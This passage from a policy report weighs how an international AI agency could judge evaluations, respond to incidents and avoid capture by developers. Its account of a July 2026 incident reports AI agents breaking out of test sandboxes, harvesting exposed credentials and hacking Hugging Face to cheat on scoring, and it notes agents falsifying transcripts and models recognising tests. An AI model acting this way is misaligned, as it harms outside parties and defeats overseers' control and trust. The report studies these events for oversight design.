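Evaluators disagreed about V4, so a council could not simply have accepted what they said. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, traced most of V4's low rating to three benchmarks: PortBench, a set of hacking puzzles, and a test of abstract reasoning. CAISI had run only some of the hacking puzzles on V4 and estimated the rest, and it scored the reasoning test differently from the public leaderboard. CAISI also gives each of its five subjects equal weight, and the hacking puzzles and the reasoning test were each V4's only benchmark in their subject. On a simple reading of that rule, the three disputed tests accounted for about half the weight in V4's rating, while three mathematics tests shared a fifth.

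Brand and Lambert also thought CAISI did too little to draw out the models' full abilities. It ran software tasks in a plain loop with a fixed budget, whereas developers train their models to work inside richer tools such as Claude Code. The research group Epoch AI, whose index applies a similar statistical method to other benchmarks, estimated the gap between open and closed models at three to seven months. Brand thinks the best open models are close to the closed ones in real use, while Lambert thinks the closed ones are further ahead.

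The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) reports that DeepSeek itself put V4 three to six months behind the frontier. In it, two American fellows estimate the general US lead at about seven months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at about 3%. These figures measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that a single number for the gap hides which abilities it covers. CAISI, for example, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to an American model released six months earlier, but similar in hacking to one released only four months earlier.

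All of these people agree that the best American models were ahead. That would be enough to apply a treaty that depended only on which country was leading, but not one that depended on whether the gap was five months or eight.

Government testers acknowledge the limits of their methods. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error than other models because its overall hacking score came from one benchmark. NIST reports that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which grew out of a group of government AI safety institutes, has published a list of "key practices and open questions". The institutes meant to coordinate their tests through this network, but Rost (2026) writes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the group weakened as the United States withdrew from commitments to joint testing.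 The UK and the United States still tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026.

The tests may also be getting harder to trust. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of outside experts, warned that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models were becoming harder to monitor. Rost cites research in which models recognised with up to 80% accuracy that they were being tested, and notes that they can change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Under a treaty, unreliable tests would be as much a problem for the agency's technical staff as for member states' diplomats.

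### Would an international staff have been believed?

Chinese reactions have been sharpest where Washington alleged wrongdoing. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale "distillation", or training their models on the outputs of American ones. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson told Washington to stop its unfounded accusations and smears, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The commerce ministry also responded (Sinocism, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). In July, Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) had reported that outside researchers saw too little evidence for a similar charge against Moonshot.

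The capability tests seem to have drawn no comparable official answer, though Chinese commentators often treat American findings about security as a pretext. Officials and state media saw the scrutiny of Kimi K3 as part of a campaign to contain China, according to *Kimi K3 under fire, part 2* (Li, 2026). The Chinese journal *Wenhua Zongheng* translated a report by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, and said in its introduction that the "security threats" in the report ultimately served to lobby the American state to suppress China.

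The record is too limited to show that governments accept measurements but reject accusations, a pattern that would favour a staff that publishes facts and leaves the council to decide who has broken the rules. CAISI's scores led to nothing except some bad publicity, and a treaty would reverse the incentives. DeepSeek now wants high scores because they attract customers. If high scores were illegal, DeepSeek would welcome a tester who found its model eight months behind, and the US government would have reason to call the test too lenient.

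An international staff would have avoided some of the criticism. No commerce secretary would have announced its results as a national victory, and it would presumably have tested models from every country for political bias. It might also have been better protected, since a treaty could require it to publish, whereas a national office can stop publishing whenever its government prefers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the American centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

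An international staff would still face other objections. It would need private tasks and have to defend its prompts, and many of its evaluators would have come from AI companies. It would also have trouble getting equal access to models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and test them without permission, but the strongest American models are closed, and testing them with safeguards off requires the developer's help. Rost points out that even the British institute depends on access that companies can withdraw. An agency with the same problem would know more about Chinese models than American ones, so Beijing would be unlikely to consider it neutral.

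People's trust in a result also depends on more than who produced it. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported the joint test in a Hong Kong newspaper without questioning the testers' motives, and wrote that it challenged Washington's anxiety about Chinese AI. CAISI had also found in May that V4 cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which did not fit Lutnick's earlier message. Publishing findings that are awkward for the government that funds them probably does more for a tester's reputation than being an international body would. Still, two close allies testing a Chinese model are far from a neutral staff. People would likely have trusted international staff more on what the scores meant, but perhaps not much more on the scores themselves.

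### Which questions need an expert

Most diplomats couldn't tell without help whether an evaluation's hacking puzzles measure the ability to attack a power grid, whether its margin of error leaves out something important, or whether the testers did enough to draw out the model's full abilities. But they could ask useful questions, such as whether a second laboratory got the same result and how the model did with the developer's own prompt. Brand and Lambert published their criticism of the V4 test 15 days after it appeared. A council with equally good advisers could have raised the same points with the staff.

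The verdict also depends on how much doubt the council will tolerate. Someone who began with no view either way about the model that passed 33 tasks should now think it about 78% likely that its true pass rate is above half. A council that required 95% confidence would clear the state, but it would find a breach if it only had to be more likely than not. If the council instead required the state to prove that its model was under the limit, the state would fail. Statisticians can calculate the 78%, but they have no special authority on whether it is enough to punish a country. They also have none on how much risk people should accept in exchange for the benefits of a technology. If the staff use the 95% standard without saying so, because scientists usually do, they have made a political decision on the council's behalf.

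The wording of a report can also hide such decisions. In December 2025 CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. Both models scored 40% on one of the two hacking benchmarks, but on the other Kimi scored 50.5% and DeepSeek 36.7%. A diplomat with no technical training could ask why the second result counts as modest.

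Supporters of councils reply that diplomats already act on nuclear and chemical evidence they could never have produced, by relying on experts. That is a good answer to the claim that ignorance disqualifies them, but Rost's objection is about the evidence. Nuclear inspectors count centrifuges and measure isotopes, and they don't need to be as capable as what they inspect. An AI test can show that an ability is present but cannot prove that it is absent, so the staff might have no equally solid result to pass on.

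This objection weakens a certificate of compliance more than a finding of breach, which only requires showing that a model has a banned ability. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts. Its true success rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%, but one success is enough to show that it can complete the attack. The staff could show the council the log of that attempt, and another laboratory could try to repeat it. If a treaty banned models that could complete a specified attack even once, diplomats could probably judge the evidence much as they judge a chemist's report, though they would still have to decide how much help from the testers was too much.

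## The July 2026 OpenAI agent incident and the council calendar

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models with some of their safeguards off, as CAISI does. The models broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No treaty covered the incident, so nobody had to decide whether a state had broken one. But the companies published dates for most of what happened, so we can check the claim that a council meeting four times a year would be too slow.

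### From the first signs to the Security Council

The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Each was supposed to break into pieces of software while staying inside a "sandbox", an isolated virtual computer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and almost all the tasks the agents later discussed with each other came from that group. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. By exploiting flaws in software that the sandboxes shared, they exchanged messages and got online. They also collected login credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet. They targeted Hugging Face because they thought it might hold answers or clues about how the test was scored.

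| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents leave each other messages, then reach the internet | One OpenAI team notices some of this in late May |
| 27 June | A security alert leads back to a cybersecurity test | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service; OpenAI repairs the damage and resumes testing | OpenAI's security staff |
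| 8–13 July | Agents get online again and break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion in the week of 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, though not which model was responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert at OpenAI leads its staff to connect the two cases | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |
| 25 July | OpenAI halts all training and use of the main model involved | OpenAI |
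| 26 August | OpenAI and outside researchers publish separate reports | The public |
| 21 September | The UN's scientific panel publishes a brief | The public |
| 23 September | The Security Council meets | Governments |

The incident's start date is open to argument. The agents sent their first message on 12 May, got online on 26 May, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. A treaty that gave a developer 72 hours to report an incident would have to specify which of these events began the 72 hours.

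### Who established the facts

Nearly all of this timeline comes from the two companies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Commercial models blocked the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. It still didn't know whose agents had attacked it.

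OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up OpenAI's name.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, provided outside confirmation. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI chose the dates the researchers could study and could redact non-public information, though METR reported that no important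 redaction went unexplained. The researchers did not check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI's response was outside their remit, so they did not examine why its staff let the test continue on 27 June, although a finding of breach might depend on that sort of question.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all regions. Its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, drew on the companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, according to the brief's web page. The panel mainly interpreted facts that others had gathered. It made no recommendations and didn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control was.

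An agency with a right to OpenAI's records could have done more by examining May and June as closely as July, questioning the staff who handled the early alerts, and checking the repairs. It could also have compared the case with incidents elsewhere, which matters because the panel found that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. It probably would not have been much quicker than METR, whose researchers needed three visits even with OpenAI's cooperation. An agency that tested dangerous models itself could also cause an accident like this one.

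### How long a council takes to meet

Suppose a council meets every 91 days and an incident is equally likely on any day. The wait for the next meeting would average 45.5 days and could be as long as 91. Governments also need time to read documents and send instructions from their capitals. If the agenda closes two weeks before each meeting to give them that time, the average wait is 45.5 days until it closes and another 14 until the meeting, or about 60 in all. The longest wait would be 105 days.

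Real calendars are less regular. The IAEA's board normally meets five times a year, in March and June, twice in September, and in November. An incident is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, so the average wait is

(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²) / (2 × 365),

where each g is the number of days between one meeting and the next. With gaps of roughly 95, 91, 14, 60 and 105 days, this comes to 44 days. The fifth meeting saves almost no time, because it comes so soon after the fourth. The executive council of the chemical weapons organisation holds three regular sessions a year, so its average wait is at least 61 days before any time for preparation. The usual picture of a quarterly council is therefore about right for nuclear inspections and a little generous for chemical weapons.

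The Security Council has no such gaps, because the UN Charter requires every member to keep a representative at headquarters so that the council can meet at any time. Yet it met on AI risks 64 days after OpenAI's disclosure, slightly longer than the average wait for a quarterly council with a two-week deadline. France convened the meeting for the week when ministers gather in New York for the General Assembly. According to the United Nations, the council had also debated AI in that week a year earlier, on 24 September 2025. The UK Government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* dates the council's first discussion of AI to 2023.

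The comparison is a little unfair to the Security Council, because nobody had asked it to rule on the incident and no AI treaty required it to act. A council that had to consider every reported incident might have met within days. Still, the Security Council's readiness to meet made no difference until a government wanted a meeting. Much of the delay in the IAEA's dealings with Iran is likewise due to politics rather than scheduling.

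Fixed meeting dates can also leave a long wait after an incident. The United Nations had scheduled its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for 6 and 7 July in Geneva, and the agents got back online on 8 July. If that dialogue had been a quarterly council meeting, the next one would have begun around 5 October, 76 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

### How much AI changes between meetings

People who think councils are too slow often point to the pace of AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield expected that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and "only once or twice a year". Belfield thought regulators could concentrate on five to ten firms. That would mean 5 to 20 runs a year, or roughly one to five between quarterly meetings, which a council could follow with some help from the staff.

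By 2026 that estimate looked low. OpenAI alone began further training of several new research models in May and June. It had released GPT-5.5 by the spring and was selling GPT-5.6 by July, so at least one new leading American model appeared within about a quarter. The number across all developers was probably higher.

But an agency that relied on counting releases would have missed the July incident, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. To catch such cases, drafters would have to require developers to report internal models and their tests.

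The UN panel's July report found that the length of the tasks agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*. At that rate, task length grows by about 35% to 68% in three months and reaches between three and eight times its starting value in a year. This trend fits the expectation of a big jump every year or two, even though someone who watched individual releases would see constant change.

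So a rule that a council adopts in January may need changing by autumn, and regular meetings may be too slow for that. Judging a past violation is different, because the evidence about a training run in July doesn't go out of date when a better model appears in September. But the remedy may go out of date. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, so an order to delete the offending model would achieve less with each month of delay.

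### Warning, stopping and ruling

Speed matters most for warnings, which don't require anyone to find a state in breach. Hugging Face published its warning within days of detecting the attack. OpenAI told the maker of the flawed software about one weakness on 6 July, a day after its staff began investigating the damage. But nobody combined the two companies' evidence until 20 July. If both had sent technical details to a shared desk, its staff might have noticed the connection a few days earlier.

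Two speakers at the Security Council asked for something similar. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for rapid reporting and secure channels between governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts. The need was already evident in 2025, when the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that published *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, ran two exercises about an urgent loss of control at an AI laboratory and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

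Governments were still learning about other cases in September. The Center on International Cooperation reports that, on the day the Security Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Secretariat staff could pass on such warnings with only level 1 or 2 authority on the scale described earlier, and a council vote would only delay the warnings.

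Stopping a dangerous activity needs more authority. By the time OpenAI disclosed its role, its staff had already shut down the test, so an order from an agency would have added little then and been more useful earlier. About 46 days passed between the first internal observation of trouble, around 26 May, and the break-in on 11 July. If OpenAI had reported the trouble at once, a council that met every 91 days would have had a roughly even chance (46/91) of meeting before the break-in. If documents were due two weeks before each meeting, the chance would have fallen to 35%. If OpenAI had reported after the 27 June alert, 14 days before the break-in, the chance would have been 15% without the document deadline and zero with it.

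This is strong support for letting someone act between meetings. But the staff would have needed more than authority, because OpenAI's own responders saw the activity on 27 June, linked it to the test and did not think they had to stop it. An agency's staff would have seen the same alert from outside the company and might have reached the same conclusion. A rule written in advance might have been more useful, for example one requiring a 48-hour halt whenever an agent gets online without permission. The developer would then have had to stop without waiting for anyone to judge how serious the case was.

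A finding of breach could have waited. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and METR's report followed 36 days later. A quarterly council would have had about a 40% chance of meeting between those dates, and it would have had to rely mainly on the companies' accounts. Fortune (2026) noted on 29 July that key dates were still missing. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, but *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) listed things OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

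Interpreting the incident took even longer. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said the immediate lesson was about basic cybersecurity failures, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson replied in October, in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026), that the panel had presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. Faster meetings would not have resolved this disagreement, which could matter a great deal under a treaty because it is easier to blame a company, and perhaps the government that regulates it, for careless supervision than for a fault in training that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

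Publicity also had some effect without any ruling. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists early responses including questions from the US Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures by two other laboratories and a bill to ban superintelligence.

Delay would do more harm if a government refused to stop, because a formal finding might then be the only way to put pressure on it in time. But refusing a valid order to halt could itself be a breach. A council could establish that much faster than it could work out what 1,200 agents had been doing, since it would only have to determine whether the staff gave the order and whether the machines kept running.

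### Faster meetings and orders that expire

A council in permanent session would remove the wait for a meeting. But every member would have to keep a delegation at headquarters that included people who understand AI, which is much easier for the United States or China than for a small country. And as the Security Council showed, ambassadors who can meet the next day may still wait for a government to request a meeting, or for instructions from home.

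Emergency meetings are cheaper and would probably work nearly as well, provided the accused state can't block them. An AI treaty could let any member or the director-general call one, as either side could under START, and require the council to meet within, say, seven days. Members would have incomplete evidence, but they need less to vote on whether to continue a halt than to find a breach.

The case for staff authority is strongest when delaying a halt could cause damage within hours. The staff could issue a temporary order, and the council would then decide whether to extend it. The superintelligence draft gives its director-general a similar power over thresholds, which lapses after 30 days. But if the council met only quarterly, just a third of 30-day halt orders (30/91) would last until its next meeting. The order would have to trigger a special meeting or last much longer.

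The rule for a deadlocked council would then determine who really had the power. If an order lapsed unless a majority voted to extend it, an accused state would only need to prevent a majority. If it continued unless a majority voted to cancel it, the staff would usually get their way, and they might start treating temporary orders as permanent. A reasonable compromise might be to let an order run for 14 days and allow one extension unless a majority objects. Any further halt would then need a council vote. The World Health Organization already lets a single official formally declare a global health emergency, but a declaration is much less intrusive than an order to shut down a laboratory.

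### What a wrong answer would cost

The case for acting quickly depends on how costly a mistake would be. Let p be the probability that a suspected danger is real, H the harm that a prompt halt would prevent if it is, and C the cost of a halt that turns out to be needless. Halting is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + H).

If the danger would do 20 times as much harm as a halt, the staff should order the halt once the danger is more than about 5% likely. These numbers are invented, and a halt could do more harm than it appears to, because rivals might send false tips to slow a competitor's work, but a short halt can at least be reversed.

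A wrong finding of breach is harder to undo because it could lead to sanctions or push a state out of the treaty. Once the activity has stopped, a quick finding also prevents much less harm than a quick halt. If the benefit of a quick finding were only half as large as the harm from a false accusation, the same formula would require a probability of at least 67%, and a cautious council would want a higher one.

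The July attack came from a test in an American laboratory. On 16 July, Hugging Face thought the attackers might be using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open model with none. The agents had also worked through other companies' services and used other people's credentials. Anyone who had to name a culprit that week might have wrongly blamed criminals or a foreign government.

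The records were also not fully reliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale. The researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and those agents were often unreliable. The researchers also misunderstood one recurring name on the message board until their third visit to OpenAI. These problems do not undermine the main findings, but a secretariat that had published its conclusions after the first visit would have had to correct some of them later, in front of the government it had accused.

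## The dismissed OpenAI researchers and evaluators' ties to developers

METR could investigate the July attack because OpenAI let METR's researchers in and gave them people to question. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that work. OpenAI dismissed him around 1 October 2026, five weeks after METR published its report. It also dismissed Mikita Balesni, who had worked on the incident too, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. Their case is relevant to the objection that developers would capture an agency's technical staff.

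### Two accounts of the dismissals

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It has not published the details.

The three researchers give different accounts of why they were dismissed. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and without examples, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denies. Wang was dismissed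 over an executive's email, which she could read because of earlier recruiting work. She says she had asked the IT department to remove her access, and that when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was trying to follow them.

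Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot release without exposing other employees or secrets, and three people who have just lost their jobs have an obvious reason to call it retaliation. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. But NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company said the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluator, which seems to imply that this work was part of the complaint. METR declined to comment.

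Even if OpenAI's version is entirely correct, evaluators still depend on employees of the company they are investigating, which decides what its staff may say and can punish them for saying too much. METR's researchers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put together the data it gave METR. The next person in Korbak's job may well consult a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question, and the evaluator would never find out what it had missed.

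Nothing public shows that this has happened. METR had already published, and OpenAI says it agrees with the three researchers' recommendations and still wants outside evaluators. The researchers fear that the company will use their dismissal to narrow METR's access, and they want it to keep Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The case also isn't evidence that METR was too friendly to OpenAI, because if Korbak's account is right, the company's concern was that its own employee was too friendly to METR.

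A treaty could give inspectors the right to interview a developer's staff without managers present, and require states to protect those who talk. The superintelligence draft also offers insiders asylum. But a government would have to enforce this protection against one of its own leading companies.

### How evaluators come to depend on developers

The three researchers' careers show how small the field is. Wang was an intern at OpenAI, led a team at the UK AI Security Institute and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, before he joined OpenAI. People also move the other way. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, worked at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind before joining the institute. Developers have therefore trained many of the people who check them. This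 does not make those people loyal, and Wang and Balesni have both criticised OpenAI in public.

Evaluators' hopes of a future job at a developer may matter more than loyalty to a former employer, because developers can pay far more than governments. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, while the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A government evaluator who expects to apply to OpenAI in two years has a reason not to embarrass it.

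Evidence from other fields is mixed. In 2018 the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. In 2014 David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more American bank regulators left for the industry when enforcement was strict, apparently because banks wanted people who understood tough rules. An AI evaluator might likewise impress a future employer by finding what others had missed. The patent result is the more worrying one for an AI agency, because evaluators, like patent examiners, make many discretionary judgements about one company at a time.

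Evaluators' dependence on developers for access is more immediate. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, which METR thought greatly improved the investigation. This was generous of OpenAI, but the researchers could not have required it. OpenAI also limited them to publishing 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than 100.

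The researchers also relied on OpenAI's tools. The AI agents that helped them analyse the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review. One described an attempt to slip malicious code into Hugging Face's software under a harmless label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR caught that example but could not rule out that the model had lied elsewhere. An international agency could use a different developer's model as a check, but it would then depend on two companies.

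Money was a smaller problem in this case. METR takes no payment for independent assessments, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. No one could take the free use as personal income, but an evaluator that had to pay for it might have had to do a smaller study.

The best evidence that dependence affects a report is in one of METR's footnotes. The researchers wrote that they need good relations with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Their motive was public-spirited, so rules about shares and salaries would do nothing to prevent this kind of influence. A legal right of entry would remove much of it, because an agency that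 could demand access would have less need for developers' goodwill.

Shared assumptions are the hardest form of capture to document. People who trained at the same few companies may agree on what counts as a normal risk or a sensible question. All seven questions METR set out to answer were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, and how they reasoned and worked together. An air crash investigator might have started with the on-call staff who let the test continue. OpenAI had agreed the scope, so the choice of questions does not prove that METR's researchers think like developers. But a secretariat made up entirely of AI researchers could easily make the same choice without any pressure.

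### The auditors of the White House accord

The American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will choose their own evaluators under a voluntary safety accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each has until 31 December to hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that they face no penalty for missing the date. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the deadline for control standards falls in January, so the companies will choose their auditors before they have settled what the auditors should check for. Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

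Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would presumably gain if companies had to buy them, but the question is fair. An auditor that gives a client a failing result may lose its business. Companies may also want the auditor's advice on fixing the problems it finds. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike in both roles after the July attack, to validate its key findings and to help identify improvements, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

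Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for this problem in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories in this group reduced their pollution.

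An AI agency could copy this by having developers pay into a fund and assigning the evaluators itself. This would work less well if only three or four organisations could do the job, because each would soon be assigned the same developer again. It would also cost far more to have a second team repeat an investigation like METR's than a pollution reading.

### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq and trained inspectors in Vienna

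States can capture inspectors too, and the UN's experience in Iraq is probably the clearest example. In 1991 the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and often kept paying them. The United States also lent it a spy plane. In the mid-1990s UNSCOM began listening to Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons, and it needed foreign intelligence services for the equipment and much of the expertise.

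The Washington Post reported in March 1999 that American intelligence had used this arrangement to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military for its own purposes, without UNSCOM's knowledge. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the accusation turned out to be partly true. UNSCOM had already left the country in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned. Its inspectors had exposed a biological weapons programme and destroyed large stocks of chemical arms. Their technical work was often very good, but the spying gave Iraq and its supporters on the Security Council a reason to dismiss all of it.

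The Security Council designed UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, to avoid this. Its staff were UN employees whom it recruited from many countries and trained itself. Iraqi oil revenue paid for its work, so it did not need governments to lend staff. Its chairman, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence services but refused to give them information in return. UNMOVIC lost some of UNSCOM's experience in the process. The new rules gave governments more reason to trust the inspectors, but the United States still invaded after UNMOVIC reported in early 2003 that it had found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

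The IAEA has also relied on the United States, mostly for training. Since 1980 its inspectors have taken courses in measuring nuclear material at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Yet the IAEA contradicted Washington about Iraq, which suggests that training alone does not make inspectors loyal to the country that provides it. In March 2003 its director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic, and that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

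The comparison suggests that who employs an inspector matters more than who trains them. Inspectors who learn to use neutron detectors at Los Alamos return to an agency that pays and instructs them, whereas many of UNSCOM's experts were still paid and instructed by their own governments. But training by OpenAI or Anthropic could influence an inspector's results more than training at Los Alamos does. A neutron detector gives much the same reading whoever taught the inspector to use it, while an AI evaluator learns habits of judgement, such as when to stop trying to draw out a model's abilities.

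### Remedies for an AI agency

The most useful lesson from Iraq is that the agency should employ and pay its inspectors itself. Evaluators on loan from a developer, or from a government institute that expects them back, would recreate the problem UNSCOM had with inspectors on loan from governments.

Mixed-nationality teams are less of a safeguard than they look. UNSCOM had them, along with a Swedish and then an Australian chairman, but they did not stop the spying, which depended on equipment and a few people. In AI inspections, they would have some value in reassuring Beijing that Americans were not working alone. They would not help against capture by companies if the team's inspectors from Brazil, India and Germany had all worked at Google. A rule that nobody may inspect a recent employer deals with that directly. Under American federal ethics rules, officials must already stay out of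 matters involving an employer of the past year, unless their agency decides otherwise.

Longer cooling-off periods before joining the agency would leave recruits' knowledge out of date, because AI changes so fast. At the rate of progress that the UN's scientific panel found, the length of task that AI agents can handle would double three to six times during a two-year wait between leaving the industry and joining the agency. A ban on joining a developer after leaving the agency avoids this problem, but good people may refuse the job unless the agency pays them to wait. For staff who serve four years, one paid year of waiting would add a quarter to the salary bill, which seems affordable for a small inspectorate. Adopting the IAEA's practice of normally limiting professional staff to seven years might make matters worse, since everyone would have to think about their next employer.

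An agency could train its staff in-house on open-weight models, but it could not teach them how OpenAI or Anthropic builds and runs its unreleased systems. The July attack involved one of those systems.

Repeat testing by a second team helps only to the extent that the two teams think differently. Suppose each team has a 30% chance of missing a violation. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Now suppose that in 20% of cases both teams miss it because they share an assumption, and that in the remaining cases each misses it independently 12.5% of the time. Each team's total is still 30%, but the chance that both miss it is

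0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125² ≈ 21%.

A second team from the same background would catch less than a third of what the first team missed, while a truly independent team would catch 70%. An agency would do better to recruit its second team from universities, security firms or accident investigators than to send more people who trained where the first team did.

Publishing dissents would be easy and would deal with the pressure that METR described. If every inspector could attach a signed disagreement to a report, a director who softened a finding to keep a developer or a government friendly would risk exposure. The IMF and the World Bank have faced accusations of altering staff work in this way. An accused state could also quote the dissents in its defence, and the agency would have to accept that. Judges on many international courts publish dissents, and states still treat the majority's judgment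 as the ruling.

Disclosure should cover advisers as well as inspectors, as the World Health Organization learned when critics asked about its flu advisers' links to drug companies.

### Capture on the council

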